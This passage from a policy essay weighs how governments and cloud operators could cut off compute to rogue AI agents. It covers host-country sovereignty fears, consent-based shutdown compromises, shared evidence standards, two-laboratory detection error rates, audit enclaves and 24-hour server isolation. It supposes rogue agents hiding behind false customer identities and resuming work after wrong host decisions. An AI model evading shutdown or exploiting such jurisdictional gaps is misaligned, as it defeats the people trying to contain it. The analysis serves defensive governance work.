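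A compute-denial system could look very much like the power these countries fear. The United States and China would almost have to lead the coalition, which would want a list of sites, quick access to customer records and a fast way to stop work in other countries. Hendrycks and colleagues might add to the suspicion, because they recommend tracking chips in a paper where they also expect states to sabotage rivals' most threatening AI projects. A host country might worry that a register of data centres could also be used to choose targets.

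However, the two sides' basic needs are compatible. A host wants to be sure that nobody abroad can stop its hospitals, ministries or companies from using their own machines. Compute denial usually requires only that an operator stop serving one customer that is using a false identity. The host still has a problem, because a system built to cut off that customer might later be used from abroad to cut off the host's own institutions.

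### Possible compromises

One compromise would let only the host government order a shutdown. Foreign governments could send evidence and request one, but they couldn't issue orders through an operator's headquarters. This would reassure hosts but make the coalition's task considerably harder. In Case B with American operators, the 90% coalition would grow from seven governments to seventeen. If the coalition asked everyone, its chance of reaching 99% would fall from 44% to 22%.

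A milder version would require the host's consent only for closing a data hall or stopping public services. The operator could still suspend an ordinary customer under its own terms of service, which is the fastest way to stop an agent, but it would have to tell the host at once and show it the evidence. The host might still suspect that Washington had secretly pressured an American operator, so it would need the right to have the account restored.

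Governments could also agree in advance on what counts as good evidence. They might require a network address and time that match the operator's logs, signs that the customer's identity is false, and technical evidence that a known model is running without its developer's permission. Governments would be more likely to act together if they trusted the evidence. A shared standard could also have helped stop a rumour like the one about the American outages in November from leading to demands for shutdowns.

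Stricter standards would catch fewer real agents. Suppose a laboratory recognises a rogue AI agent 90% of the time and mistakes a legitimate customer for a rogue agent 5% of the time. If governments required two independent laboratories to agree, the false alarm rate would fall to 0.25%, but the laboratories would confirm only 81% of real agents. The second test would also take time. Governments might therefore accept one laboratory's finding as enough to isolate a few servers and require two for anything larger.

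The operator and the model's developer may be reluctant to share the necessary data. The Future Society describes secure computing enclaves in which outside auditors could examine a model without its weights leaving the site. A few dozen to a few hundred GPUs might be enough for an enclave. Investigators could perhaps use one to compare a suspicious copy with the developer's original. The host, the developer and the coalition would all have to trust it, so they would need to build and test it well before an emergency.

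Hosts might more readily accept a temporary measure, in which the operator isolates the suspicious servers for 24 hours and reconnects them if the host objects. The coalition would then need the host not to object, which is easier to get overnight than a signed order. The agent could resume its work if the host made the wrong decision, but investigators would have had time to save evidence and warn other operators.

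Hosts would have more reason to trust these arrangements if the same rules applied to the United States and China. Most accelerators are in the United States, so a rogue AI agent could easily run on American machines while attacking Brazil or India. If American operators had to respond to Brazilian evidence as quickly as Brazilian operators responded to American evidence, the system would look less like a way for the United States to cut off other countries. The US government would have to accept that false alarms from abroad might sometimes interrupt an American company's work.
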